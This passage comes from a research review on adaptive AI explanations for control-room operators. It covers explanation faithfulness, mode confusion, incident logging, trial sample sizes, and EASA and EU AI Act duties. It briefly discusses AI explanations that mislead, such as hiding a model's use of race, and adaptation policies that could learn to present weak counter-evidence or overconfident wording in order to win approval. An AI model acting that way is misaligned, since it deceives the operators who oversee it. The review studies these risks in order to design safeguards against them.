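- *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) asks an observer to predict the model's answer to a slightly different question, with and without its explanation. The paper reports that models' explanations of their own answers do help with such predictions.

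The second result is encouraging, but an explanation can help people predict an AI's behaviour without revealing its reasons. The misleading bail explanation matched 98.2% of the model's predictions but left out the model's use of race. To expose that omission, the test questions would have to change a defendant's race while keeping everything else the same. For the two pressure sensors, the questions would have to include cases where the readings differ.

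*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) calls models' explanations of their own answers "questionably faithful". The same model can give different outputs and explanations for an identical input, and asking for an explanation may also change the decision. If one language model both advised operators and explained its advice, a trainee who received a long explanation might therefore get a different recommendation from an expert who received none. The system should settle the recommendation before it generates any explanation.

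In many control systems, a separate program would make the recommendation and the language model would only describe it. The test in *RFEval* doesn't suit that arrangement, because an explanation written afterwards can't have caused the recommendation. The designer would instead have to compare the explanation with a record of the program's calculation.

### Which safeguards would help?

Keeping a fixed record of the evidence, separate from its presentation, would expose a statistic the language model invented, but not a misleading selection of true facts. The record also has to come from the AI's own calculation. If it came from rules that only imitate the AI, as in the bail study, every version of the explanation could repeat the same misleading reason.

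Requiring every version of an explanation to show uncertainty and counter-evidence would address selective omission. The bail study offers some support for this. When an explanation included race and gender alongside the facts that students wanted to see, only 10% trusted the model, almost the same share as among students who saw its real rules. But the students immediately recognised why race mattered, while a busy controller might overlook a technical warning or stop reading one that appears with every recommendation.

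The adaptation policy must not choose the counter-evidence, or it could learn to show the weakest objection. A separate rule could choose it instead, always selecting the smallest change in the situation that would reverse the recommendation, such as the third aircraft flying 500 feet lower. The designer would also have to fix the counter-evidence's position and size on the display, so that the policy could not make it hard to notice.

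Letting people question the AI may help too. Lakkaraju and Bastani gave six other students a tool that could show, for example, how the model treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the model. Six people are too few to establish much, and operators who are confident in the advice may not question it.

The recommendation against learning from approval alone has the strongest experimental support, because Wen, Zhong and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward directly. The designer of an operational system could use only simulator exercises with known answers to teach the policy which evidence to show, with a reward that reflects the harm each mistake would cause. Ratings from live work could still help with matters such as text size and unfamiliar abbreviations. The designer shouldn't use them to set how certain the wording sounds, because operators may accept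 advice worded as "safe separation" more often than advice worded as "probably safe separation", even when only the second is true.

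## Can people still monitor a system whose explanations change?

An adaptation policy that rewards correct decisions instead of approval still changes the explanation from one moment to the next, and people have to interpret those changes. If a third aircraft disappears from an explanation, the controller might conclude that it has flown clear, that the AI no longer ranks it as important, or that the interface has shortened the message. Colleagues may still see the aircraft in the explanations on their own screens, and investigators may later need to know exactly when it disappeared from the controller's.

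### Mode confusion

A mode is a state in which a system behaves in a particular way, such as a phone's "do not disturb" setting. Mode confusion occurs when the operator's idea of the machine differs from its actual state. *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* mentions four airline accidents involving mode problems, which it traces to misidentifying the current mode, not understanding how the system behaves in it, and difficulty with prediction. In *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, Sarter and Woods point out that flexible technology requires supervisors to know more about the system and keep track of which mode it is in.

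Adaptive explanations add to the modes an operator has to keep track of. If an assistant has three modes, as the air traffic tool CODA does, and three levels of explanation, the operator has nine combinations to track.

*Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) lists four design flaws that can lead to mode confusion, and an adaptive explanation could easily have them all:

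- The mode changes without a command from the user. The display might shorten because an estimate of the controller's workload has risen.
- The system behaves the same way in every mode except one or a few. The display might name a third aircraft in every view except the shortest.
- Nothing tells the user that the mode has changed.
- The user misinterprets the interface, for example by reading a blank space as "no other traffic".

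The cockpit system that Wen and colleagues tested could leave out a sentence because it estimated that the pilot was overloaded, so a missing sentence was not necessarily a sign of anything about the aircraft.

An explanation can also change because the AI's priorities have changed. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025) trained an agent to steer one simulated aircraft around a circular no-fly zone. A bar chart showed how sensitive the agent's estimate of its best action was to each input. The bars for the zone's position peaked as the aircraft passed it and then shrank, while the bar for the distance to the target grew. An operator can tell from a shrinking bar that the input now matters less to the agent's estimate, but only if the interface doesn't also remove bars to save space.

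Some invented numbers show how much less an operator can infer from a blank space when the view changes. Suppose a tool finds a relevant third aircraft in 10 of every 100 recommendations. The full view always names it, the short view never does, and each view appears at random half the time.

| What the controller sees | Recommendations | With a third aircraft that the tool found but didn't show |
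|---|---|---|
| Full view, no third aircraft | 45 | 0 |
| Short view | 50 | 5 (10%) |
| No third aircraft, view unknown | 95 | 5 (about 5%) |

A blank space in the full view means that the tool found no third aircraft, but in the short view it doesn't change the chance of one, which is still 10%. In practice the chance would probably be higher, because the interface would shorten explanations in heavy traffic, when a third aircraft is more likely to matter.

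Information that reappears can also mislead operators. On Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The flight director, whose bars show the pilot how to steer, stayed switched on. Its bars disappeared and came back several times as the readings changed, and their return may have suggested that the guidance was valid again. AIN's *Final AF447 Report Suggests Pilot Slavishly Followed Flight Director Pitch-Up Commands* (2012) describes how the pilot kept pulling the stick back until the aircraft stalled. The accident had many causes, but it is a good reason to tell operators, whenever an explanation reappears, why it had disappeared.

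*Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) recommends keeping the current mode permanently visible, giving clear notice of changes and showing what will trigger the next one. A permanent label on the explanation panel, such as "Short view: 1 relevant aircraft hidden", would largely do this and take about a second to read. Including the number matters because operators would soon stop noticing "short view" alone.

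### Accuracy and predictability

A display that changes according to a simple rule might be easier to monitor. Gajos, Everitt and colleagues (2008), in *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces*, tested this with 23 users of office software, who had to find and click a series of buttons in a modified version of Microsoft Word. The program copied eight buttons to an extra toolbar, choosing the most recently used ones in the predictable version and random ones in the other. The researchers arranged the sequences so that the toolbar contained the right button either 50% or 70% of the time.

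| Measure | 50% accurate | 70% accurate | Random | Predictable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish the task | 197 seconds | 177 seconds | 186 seconds | 188 seconds |
| Use of the toolbar when it had the right button | 71% | 86% | 79% | 78% |
| Feeling of control (out of 7) | 3.80 | 4.66 | 3.73 | 4.73 |

In the toolbar study, greater accuracy made people faster, while predictability gave them a stronger sense of control but had no clear effect on speed. This is weak evidence for choosing a complex policy that chooses well over a simple one that operators can follow. The toolbar only held copies of buttons that also stayed in their usual places, so a bad choice wasted little more than a glance. Participants also knew which button they were looking for, whereas a controller doesn't know that a warning is missing.

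Participants often assumed that the random toolbar was trying to guess what they needed or to help them. Control room operators could similarly assume that a detail disappeared from an explanation for a reason, for instance because the AI had checked the third aircraft and ruled it out.

Letting people change the explanations themselves avoids bad guesses by the system. According to *Say It or Grab It?* (2026), Findlater and McGrenere found that adaptable menus, which users customise, were faster than adaptive ones, which change automatically, and that most participants preferred them. The paper adds that people find customising an interface especially burdensome when time is short, which is when a controller would most want a shorter explanation.

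### What controllers learned from a list of aircraft

In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) showed controllers two AI agents managing a simulated sector. Hawk follows rules and decides one instruction at a time, while Falcon plans the routes of all the aircraft together. For a selected aircraft, the display marked the "relevant aircraft", the traffic that constrained the agent's choices, and a scrolling list showed the agent's recent instructions. Falcon's display also drew its plans. The controllers thought aloud as they watched.

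Hawk marked a slow aircraft, TomJet, as relevant because a faster one was catching up with it. The controllers noticed that the difference in speed was only 12 knots, "which is basically nothing", and concluded that Hawk was too cautious. At 12 knots, the gap shrinks by one nautical mile every five minutes, so aircraft ten miles apart would take 25 minutes to reach the five-mile minimum.

If an adaptive display had hidden the relevant aircraft because the controllers were busy, they would have seen only Hawk's instructions. An over-cautious instruction is still safe, so nothing on the radar would have looked wrong, and they might have assumed Hawk was responding to other traffic. They could have suspected the instruction was unnecessary, but they would have had to guess why Hawk gave it.

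Something similar happened with another aircraft, AKK8. The controllers could see that Hawk kept giving it headings long after a competent controller would have let it resume its own navigation. They called this "over controlling" but couldn't work out why Hawk was doing it. Hiding the relevant aircraft would probably have left them unable to explain Hawk's behavior in the TomJet case too. It would also remove one way to notice the more dangerous mistake, in which the agent overlooks an aircraft that should be on the list.

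Controllers would also take longer to recognise a pattern if the display did not always show the relevant aircraft. One controller described becoming steadily more negative about an agent as it repeated a mistake. Suppose Hawk overreacts to one aircraft slowly catching up with another in one of every 20 instructions, and a controller has to see three cases to recognise the habit. That takes about 60 instructions if the relevant aircraft are always visible, and about 180 if the display shows them only a third of the time. If it shows them only in quiet periods, the controller may never learn how the agent reasons in heavy traffic.

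The controllers found Falcon's full plans "a lot to interpret", so a reasonable compromise would be to keep the relevant aircraft permanently visible and let controllers open the plans when they want them. However, the findings are preliminary. Procter and colleagues don't report how many controllers took part, and the controllers watched instead of directing traffic. The display helped them diagnose a fault, but nobody used a version without the markings, so the study can't show how many faults they would have missed without them.

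### Signallers who intervene less

Understanding a system may change how closely people supervise it. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, observed 21 railway signallers at work in four British control centres. The signallers' Automatic Route Setting system (ARS) uses the timetable to set routes for trains and determines which late trains get priority. It doesn't show which route it will set next, so signallers rely on experience to judge when to step in.

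A researcher watched each signaller for 90 minutes and recorded their activity every five seconds. On average, signallers spent 48% of the time only monitoring, 9% intervening and 22% on "quiet time", such as chatting or making tea. But individuals spent from 1% to 19% of the time intervening and from 4% to 66% on quiet time, even though traffic at each workstation barely differed between observations.

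The signallers also rated 19 statements about ARS. The researchers analysed 19 people's answers, comparing those who did the most of each activity at their workstation with those who did the least. Compared with the five who intervened most, the eight who intervened least agreed more that they understood how ARS worked and why it made its decisions, and that they trusted it. They also felt more certain that it would cope with a situation even when they had no reason to expect it to. Signallers with more quiet time found ARS easier to understand and had more confidence in decisions they were unsure about. Time spent monitoring was not related to any of the ratings.

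This could be justified trust, since someone who knows what ARS will do can leave it alone when it is about to do the right thing. As a group, the signallers didn't trust it blindly. They all agreed that it worked well in normal conditions, but most thought it worked badly during disruption. However, certainty without a reason sounds more like complacency, and Balfe and colleagues warn that their results may have important implications for it.

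The study can't settle the question because it didn't measure whether the interventions were necessary. A signaller who rarely intervenes may be skipping pointless corrections or missing important ones. Complacency would do the most harm during disruption, but most of the observations took place when trains were running smoothly, and the analysis excluded two with significant disruption. People who rarely intervene may also overestimate their understanding because they seldom test it.

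There are also statistical reasons for caution. Comparing 19 statements across three activities makes 57 tests, of which about three would reach significance by chance. The researchers found nine significant results, so the overall pattern is probably real, but any single result could be due to chance. One signaller, observed twice at the same workstation on days without problems, intervened far more on one day than on the other, so a single 90-minute session may be a poor guide to a person's habits.

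An explanation that improves understanding could reduce interventions because signallers leave more correct routes alone or because they miss more wrong ones. Researchers could distinguish the two in a simulator by including some wrong routes and counting how many each signaller corrects. Until someone does that, an interface shouldn't explain less just because signallers rarely intervene.

### Crews and shift handovers

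Two people who receive different explanations may each think they know what the other knows. A trainee might see that a third aircraft rules out a right turn, while the supervisor sees only "turn left, separation seven miles". If the supervisor asks whether the advice looks good and the trainee says yes, the supervisor may not realise that the recommendation depends on that third aircraft.

The experiments on adaptive explanations offer no direct evidence about shared situation awareness, which is how far the members of a crew have a common and correct understanding of events, because Akash and colleagues, Wen and colleagues, and Matarese and colleagues all tested one person at a time. The controllers who watched Hawk and Falcon provide slightly more relevant evidence. In one published comment, a controller says "we don't understand", which suggests that they worked through the problem together.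 A shared display makes that easier, but Procter and colleagues didn't compare it with separate ones.

The risk has to be inferred from how crews check each other. Suppose two controllers each catch 60% of wrong recommendations and work independently. Together they would catch 84%, because both would miss only 16% (40% of 40%). If the second controller's display leaves out the evidence and that controller goes along with the first, the pair catches 60%, the same as the first controller alone.

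Crew members may benefit from having different views, because people who look at the same display may make the same mistake. Two controllers who both read a persuasive explanation may therefore catch far fewer than 84%. They could instead agree that one will study the AI's reasons while the other checks the radar without them. But an interface that adapts separately to each person could leave both with the short view at the busiest moment, without either knowing.

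Shift handovers add another problem because the person taking over has missed the earlier changes. *Calm Agent* (2026), a paper on interfaces that people check only from time to time, argues that critical states must be immediately clear to someone who didn't see the transition. On Flight 447, for example, the captain returned to the cockpit partway through the emergency, when the stall warning kept stopping and starting because the measured airspeed repeatedly fell too low for the system to accept. The interruptions may have made it much harder for him to work out what was happening.

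An adaptive interface could reduce this risk by returning to a standard full view at every handover, so that the new operator does not start with a display tailored to the previous one. It should also discard its short-term estimates of the outgoing operator's workload and trust, and list any important information it hid during the shift. Nobody appears to have tested such a reset, and reading the full view would lengthen the handover.

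### Reconstructing what an operator saw

After an incident, investigators have to find out what the display showed as well as what the AI recommended. This was already difficult with older automation. AIN reports that Flight 447's data recorder couldn't record the flight director's behaviour, so investigators had to reconstruct it from other data. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *AF447 Report Triggers Alarm Bells* (2011), the French investigators asked authorities to require image recorders that capture the entire instrument panel.

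An adaptive explanation makes reconstruction harder because the same recommendation can look different to each person and change within seconds. Whatever the law requires, a useful log would contain at least the following:

| What to log | What it helps investigators to establish |
|---|---|
| The evidence behind the recommendation | Whether the AI had detected the third aircraft |
| The exact text, graphics and sounds on each person's display | Whether the operator and their colleagues had the same information |
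| The operator model's estimate and the signals behind it | Why the interface shortened the explanation |
| The version and settings of the adaptation policy | Whether the policy worked as designed or an update had changed it |
| The time of every change, on one shared clock | How long the operator had to read each item |
| Requests for detail, dismissals and decisions | What the operator did with the explanation |

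Suppose the AI recommends a left turn at 10:42:05 and the display names the third aircraft. At 10:42:08 the workload estimate crosses a threshold and the name disappears. The controller looks up at 10:42:10 and accepts the advice four seconds later. Investigators who had a log of only the recommendation, the explanation and the decision could infer that the controller ignored the third aircraft. If the log also recorded changes to the display, they could see that the name was visible for three seconds and had gone by the time the controller decided. They would still need gaze data or the controller's account to know whether the controller had seen the name.

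The log has to keep the actual output of the display. Storing only the inputs and rerunning the policy later would save space, but this works only if the same inputs always produce the same display. A policy that learns during service may have changed since the incident, and a language model may word the explanation differently each time. Rerunning the software also shows what the display should have contained, which could hide a fault that stopped a warning from appearing.

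### Mallard's replayable history

Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, describe an agent designed to keep most of its reasoning for later. Mallard guides aircraft along fixed routes with parallel lanes. It works through a cycle every few seconds:

1. It simulates up to an hour of traffic, including variations in wind, slow responses from pilots and a loss of radio contact.
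2. If two aircraft would come too close, it classifies the conflict by their vertical movement, relative heading and relative speed. There are 36 combinations.
3. It takes the first suitable solution from a ranked list, such as moving both aircraft into different lanes, and changes only the part of each plan that caused the conflict.
4. It simulates the whole sector again. If the change creates another conflict, it tries to solve that too, and goes back to try a different solution if it can't.
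5. It accepts the first plan that keeps every aircraft safely apart.

For training and review, an instructor can scrub through a timeline of these decisions, as with a video. The timeline links each conflict to its class, the chosen solution and the resulting changes to the plan. It also links each instruction to the condition that triggered it and the manoeuvre it belonged to. The live display shows only the planned paths, the points where Mallard's instructions are expected, instructions ready for approval, and conflict alerts with suggested solutions. The reasoning appears only when controllers ask for it.

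This division depends on the purpose of the display, not on an estimate of the controller's state, so the live display always leaves out the same kind of detail. This avoids one cause of mode confusion. The history could also show controllers that Mallard stops at the first safe plan, even if another would give a shorter route. A controller who sees only the suggested solution might assume that Mallard compared every option.

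However, controllers would have to ask for the reasons during live work, so they might not notice a fault like Hawk's excessive caution until a review. The history also records what Mallard decided, not what the controller saw, so an investigator would still need a log of the live display and of any details the controller opened. Kent and colleagues have built prototypes of both displays but have not yet tested their effectiveness with controllers.

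### Skills that novices never develop

Reviews would matter even more for trainees, because an interface that hides the reasoning from them could keep them dependent on it. For example, if a novice responds slowly and the operator model classifies this as overload, the policy shortens the explanation. The novice then learns less about why the advice makes sense, stays slow, and keeps getting the short version. Fast learners would escape this loop, but slower learners would keep missing the reasoning, even though they need it most.

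Long experience with a system may not teach operators why it makes its decisions. The signallers that Balfe and colleagues observed had each used ARS for at least five years, yet the statement about why it made its decisions scored lowest of those about understanding. ARS doesn't explain its decisions, so this fits the idea that people learn what a system does more easily than why it does it. But the study had no comparison group that received explanations, and no long-term experiment has followed novices who use an adaptive explanation.

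Training could cover what the live display leaves out. The nuclear plant study suggests that trainees may learn more if they attempt a problem before they see the reasoning. An instructor could pause a recorded conflict, ask the trainee which aircraft matter, and then reveal the AI's list. Occasional exercises without explanations would show whether the trainee could still find the third aircraft alone. They would also help experienced controllers keep the skill.

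### How people behave when measured

Operators who know that a system is measuring them may act differently, which makes both the operator model and the log less reliable. The signallers knew that a researcher sat nearby recording what they did. She asked them to act as if she weren't there, but some may still have monitored the trains more attentively than usual. An operator model would measure people on every shift, so they might get used to it, but they would also have time to learn how it responds.

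Operators could then try to control how the display adapts. If slow responses make it shrink, a controller who wants the full explanation might answer quickly and read afterwards. Under some of the policies that Akash and colleagues tested, people could keep the thermal images by agreeing with the robot. This is a bad habit to encourage in anyone whose job includes rejecting wrong advice. No one has reported operators doing this, but it would be a sensible way to keep information they need. A button that always opens the full explanation would remove the reason to do it.

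Managers could create a similar problem by using the log to judge performance. If they praise controllers who open more explanations, controllers will open explanations they have no time to read, and investigators will no longer be able to tell from the log which ones were read. An employer could limit the detailed log to safety investigations and training, and let operators see what it contains about them. The interface should also show operators what it measures and how that affects the display. This makes the measurements easier to manipulate, but operators who don't know why their display changes can't monitor it properly.

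## How should an adaptive interface be tested and approved?

Operators may need weeks to learn how a display responds to them, so a single laboratory session can't show how they will eventually use it. A convincing trial would follow qualified operators and trainees in a simulator for that long, compare the adaptive explanation with simpler ones, and include enough wrong advice to show whether people catch it. Existing trials have not met this standard, usually because they were brief, used non-experts or contained no wrong advice.

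### Four displays to compare

Four groups of operators would work through the same scenarios with the same AI advice, and only the explanation would differ. One group would use the best fixed explanation, operators in another would select their own, and a third group would use the adaptive one. Designers should choose the fixed explanation in a pilot study with other operators, because choosing it from the trial's own results would exaggerate how good it is.

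The fourth group would use a replayed explanation, which copies the changes that the adaptive display made for another operator in a different scenario. The replay has the same mix of long and short versions, but their timing does not depend on the person using it.

| Comparison | What a difference would show |
|---|---|
| Adaptive and best fixed | Whether adapting is worthwhile overall |
| Adaptive and operator-selected | Whether the system chooses better than the operator |
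| Adaptive and replayed | Whether the timing of the changes matters |
| Replayed and best fixed | What a changing mix of explanations does when its timing is arbitrary |

Better timing could come from measuring the operator or from following the traffic. If an engine fails 20 minutes into a scenario, nearly everyone's workload rises, and a rule that shortens explanations during engine failures would need no sensors. Midwood suggests comparing adaptation based on the pilot's state with adaptation based only on the mission, and expects measuring pilots to help only when the estimate of their state is valid and leads to an effective response.

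The trial also has to control how closely the advice resembles what operators would have done on their own. Fennedy and colleagues describe MAHALO, a European project that varied both this resemblance and the amount of explanation given to air traffic controllers. The resemblance affected the results, while the amount of explanation had no overall effect. If one group received more familiar advice, the researchers could mistake the effect of that familiarity for an effect of the display.

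### What should go wrong during the trial

The experimenters need to introduce two kinds of error separately: wrong advice from the AI and wrong estimates from the operator model. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, the operator model is wrong 10% of the time, and these errors are independent, they coincide in only one case in 1,000. But this combination could be especially dangerous, because a controller with time to read might get the shortest explanation just when the advice is wrong.

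Experimenters can create false estimates by overriding the operator model or disconnecting a sensor. Midwood also recommends testing with corrupted data, lost communications and gradual changes that make the model less accurate. Trial participants should not be people whose data trained the operator model, since the model may work much worse for anyone else.

Some test emergencies should be unlike anything in the AI's training data. Others should begin after a long quiet period, when the operator model has just classified the operator as underloaded and the display is full of text. Crews should handle some emergencies together, because a display that helps one person may leave a colleague less well informed.

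Researchers could follow trainees through several months of exercises to see whether the policy keeps up with their growing expertise. Afterwards, the trainees should also solve some conflicts without AI help, to check that the display hasn't hindered their learning, even if it improved their performance.

The main outcome should be the correct rejection rate, reported with the share of correct advice that operators accept. This fits EASA's concept paper, which defines a relevant explanation as one that people can use to judge whether a decision or action is appropriate.

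### How many wrong recommendations does it take?

Suppose operators reject 50% of wrong recommendations with the best fixed explanation, and the designer hopes to raise this to 70%. The number of wrong recommendations needed in each condition is approximately:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

*p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rejection rates. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, the chance of finding a difference when there is none. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, the chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. With rates of 0.5 and 0.7, the calculation is 7.84 × 0.46 ÷ 0.04, or about 90.

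An AI tool that is wrong 1% of the time must make about 9,000 recommendations to produce 90 wrong ones. A controller who sees 40 recommendations a shift would need 225 shifts to see that many, and that would test only one of the four displays. Researchers therefore have to plant errors in a simulator, where they can also let people accept dangerous advice without harming anyone.

Smaller improvements require far more data. So does showing that a display which saves effort doesn't make people worse at catching errors:

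| What the trial should show | Wrong recommendations per condition | Total recommendations at a 1% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| A rise from 50% to 70% | About 90 | 9,000 |
| A rise from 60% to 70% | About 350 | 35,000 |
| A fall of less than 10 percentage points, if the true rate is 70% with both displays | About 330 | 33,000 |
| A fall of less than 5 percentage points, if the true rate is 70% with both displays | About 1,300 | 130,000 |

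These figures assume that every response is independent. But someone who catches one wrong recommendation is more likely to catch the next, so six responses from one person provide less information than one response from each of six people. Researchers therefore multiply the total by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of wrong recommendations each person sees and *ρ* (rho) is how similar one person's responses are, from 0 to 1. If *m* is 6 and *ρ* is 0.2, the total doubles to about 180 wrong recommendations, or 30 operators, per condition, so four separate groups would need 120 operators. Having each operator use all four displays would require fewer people, but what they learned with one display would affect how they used the next.

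Planting errors also makes people more alert than they would be at work. To avoid this, a trial could show operators hundreds of correct recommendations and then measure their response to the first wrong one. Each operator can be surprised like this only once, so detecting the rise from 50% to 70% would take about 90 operators per display. Few employers could spare that many, so several control centres would probably have to run the trial together. Using this method only for the adaptive display and the best fixed display would reduce the number of operators needed.

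### Approving a policy that keeps learning

Suppose a trial shows that an adaptation policy works, and the policy then continues to learn in the control room. Within months, operators could be using a policy that nobody has tested. Midwood recommends that operational systems use validated versions with controlled updates and a way to restore an earlier version, instead of modifying themselves without limits during a mission. For explanations, this could work as follows:

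1. The designer fixes the set of explanations that the policy can choose from, and operators test all of them.
2. The policy stays frozen while in use. It collects data, but engineers train any new version separately.
3. The engineers run past cases through the old and new versions to find where their choices differ. Operators then test those cases in the simulator, along with emergencies that the past cases don't include.
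4. Every workstation receives the approved version between shifts, and the previous version remains available.

The set of possible explanations has to be small enough to test. Three levels of detail in two formats make six explanations, and using them in ten kinds of situation makes 60 combinations. Testing each combination with 90 wrong recommendations would require 5,400 of them. The designer could reduce this number by allowing only the fullest explanation in the most dangerous situations.

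A policy can choose an approved explanation at the wrong time, so testing each explanation separately isn't enough. Step 3 tests the new version's choices.

Some events should trigger a retest even if the policy itself hasn't changed. The most important is an update to the AI that gives the advice, because the updated AI may make mistakes that operators haven't learned to catch. Others include new sensors, new operating procedures and a new group of operators. The interface should also be retested if operators agree with the AI more often but its advice hasn't improved, since the explanations may have become more persuasive. *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, 2026) similarly suggests that authorities ask how a company will detect and manage worsening performance, changing data, misuse and unexpected behaviour after deployment.

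The system also needs a fixed explanation to fall back on when a sensor fails or the operator model is too uncertain. The obvious choice is the fixed explanation that performed best in the trial. Operators should practise with it regularly so that they don't face an unfamiliar display during a failure. The fallback would be less disruptive if this explanation were also the normal display and the system adapted it only when the case for a change was strong.

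### EASA's guidance and proposals

The most detailed official advice on explanations comes from EASA's 2024 concept paper, which isn't binding. It describes its contents as a first set of usable objectives and not as definitive guidance. Besides matching the level of detail to the user and the situation, a company seeking approval should decide when each explanation will appear:

- Before an action, the system should inform people if the outcome will affect the operation. For example, a crew should know that the AI is about to lower the undercarriage, because this changes how the aircraft performs.
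- During an action, the system should explain strategic choices with long-term effects.
- After an action, the explanation can wait for a request or appear automatically. EASA sees no benefit in a real-time explanation when the situation is time-critical.

Users should also be able to request an explanation or more detail when they need it. An adaptive display that removed the full explanation during busy periods would not meet this objective.

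Another objective is for the company to ensure that each explanation is valid. EASA suggests ways to meet several of its other objectives, but none for this one. This is a large gap, because a clear and well-timed explanation may still misrepresent how the system reached its output.

EASA also limits where it will initially accept machine learning. It excludes supervised learning, in which a model trains on examples with known answers, from components at the two highest assurance levels for aircraft equipment. These levels cover functions whose failure would have the worst consequences. The limit is stricter for unsupervised learning, which finds patterns without known answers.

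The 2024 paper leaves reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, for a later edition. An adaptation policy that learns which displays lead to good decisions could fall into this category. EASA (2026) added reinforcement learning in *Proposed Issue 03* of the concept paper, but that issue is still a draft, and comments were due by 12 August 2026.

Binding aviation rules are further away. EASA's first rulemaking proposal on AI, published in November 2025, contains what EASA calls detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. According to AIN, EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 that would apply the framework to each area of aviation. That proposal isn't in the list of recent work that EASA presented in September 2026. Until EASA completes this process, a company can use the concept paper to prepare for approval but can't assume that following it will be enough.

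### Nuclear control rooms

US regulations require applicants for new nuclear plants to submit a control room design that reflects state-of-the-art human factors principles. NUREG-0711 describes how Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff review the work behind such a design. It is guidance, so applicants can propose another way to satisfy the regulations.

NUREG-0711 includes integrated system validation, in which crews use the complete control room design in a realistic simulator. The scenarios cover normal operation, accidents, and failures of instruments and displays. The applicant chooses the pass/fail measures in advance. This validation suits adaptive explanations well because it tests crews with the procedures and alarms they would use on the job, and the scenarios could also include failures of the operator model.

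However, such validation may involve too few wrong recommendations to measure error detection precisely. If six crews each encountered three, that would make 18, a fifth of the 90 needed to show a rise in the detection rate from 50% to 70%. The test might expose a serious design fault, but it couldn't show that adapting the explanation was better than leaving it fixed. NUREG-0711 also sets no level of detail for AI explanations.

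### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its main requirements for high-risk systems don't apply yet. High-risk systems include AI safety components used to run road traffic or to supply electricity, gas, heating or water. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026. According to the European Parliament, the requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, and from 2 August 2028 to AI safety components in products that already have their own EU safety laws.

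The Act distinguishes between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it, such as a grid company. It doesn't mention adaptive explanations, so the last column of this table is an interpretation:

| Article | Main duty | What it could mean for an adaptive explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system must be able to log events automatically | The log should include changes to the explanation |
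| 13 | Providers must give deployers the information they need to interpret and use the system | Instructions should describe when the explanation changes and what it can leave out |
| 14 | The design must let the people overseeing the system understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of over-reliance and override it | Short versions must not hide the evidence people need to reject advice |
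| 15 | Providers must reduce the risk that a system which keeps learning will reinforce its own biased outputs | The policy shouldn't learn from operator reactions without checking how its displays influenced them |
| 26 | Deployers must assign competent people to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months and inform workers before using it | Operators should know that the system will monitor them and adapt their display |
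| 43 | A system that keeps learning doesn't need a new assessment for changes that its provider planned and included in the first one | The provider should define the permitted changes before approval |

None of these articles specifies how much explanation an operator should see or how quickly. Article 13 mainly concerns information for the organisation using the AI, so a thorough manual could help a grid company comply even if the engineer's screen shows no reasons. Article 14 addresses the operator's needs more directly, but the designer must still work out what those needs require in a particular control room.

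The Act applies less directly to aviation. Under the provision reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 108*, aviation rules on AI safety components must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account. These include Articles 12 to 15 but not 26 or 43. An aircraft manufacturer will therefore have to follow the resulting aviation rules, which EASA is still preparing.

The 2026 amendment takes a similar approach to machinery, which could affect AI tools in process plants. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary on the change, explains that the European Commission must add the high-risk requirements to the machinery rules. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, the amendment also narrows the definition of a safety component from 2 August 2028. Designers will have to check whether their system still meets that definition.

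### The ban on inferring emotions at work

Article 5 of the Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, whereas the high-risk requirements do not apply yet. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission interprets the ban as covering inferences from biometric data, such as a person's face, voice or heartbeat. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's courts can settle what the Act means.

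The Act treats fatigue differently from emotions. One of its recitals, which help courts interpret the law, lists emotions such as anger, sadness and satisfaction, but excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. Its example is systems that detect fatigue in professional pilots or drivers to prevent accidents. A camera that detects drooping eyelids is therefore outside the ban, provided the system doesn't also use the images to infer the pilot's mood.

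Many of the signals proposed for adaptive explanations fall somewhere between fatigue and emotion:

| Signal and what the system infers | Likely position under the ban |
|---|---|
| Eyelid movement, to detect fatigue | Outside the ban |
| Requests for detail or agreement with advice, to estimate needs or trust | Probably outside, because these aren't normally biometric data |
| Brain activity or pupil size, to estimate workload | Uncertain, because the recital doesn't mention mental effort |
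| Brain activity or gaze, to estimate trust | Uncertain, because trust can be a judgement about reliability or a feeling |
| Heart activity or skin conductance, to estimate stress | Uncertain, because stress is both physical and emotional |
| Face or voice, to detect anger or frustration | Banned unless the medical or safety exception applies |

The emergency response framework by Fernando and colleagues would use nearly all of these signals, including emotion inferred from the face and voice. Its designers could argue that adapting explanations in an emergency serves a safety purpose. But the Commission's guidelines interpret the exception narrowly, so that it doesn't permit general monitoring of stress at work. The argument is also weaker because no trial has yet shown that inferring emotions helps people make safer decisions.

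Even when the exception applies, the Act classifies emotion recognition as high-risk and requires deployers to inform the people exposed to it. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, indicates that the 2026 amendment did not generally postpone such transparency duties.

Operators may also resist monitoring for practical reasons. Midwood notes that military pilots may avoid health care because they fear losing permission to fly, and suggests keeping data for real-time support separate from medical and personnel decisions. Without that separation, the pilots whose fatigue or stress most needs attention could be the least willing to wear the sensors.

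A policy that adapts only to the traffic, the time left to decide and the operator's own requests would avoid most of these problems, so it is especially useful to compare it with one that measures the operator. If both work equally well, designers have little reason to collect brain or heart data.
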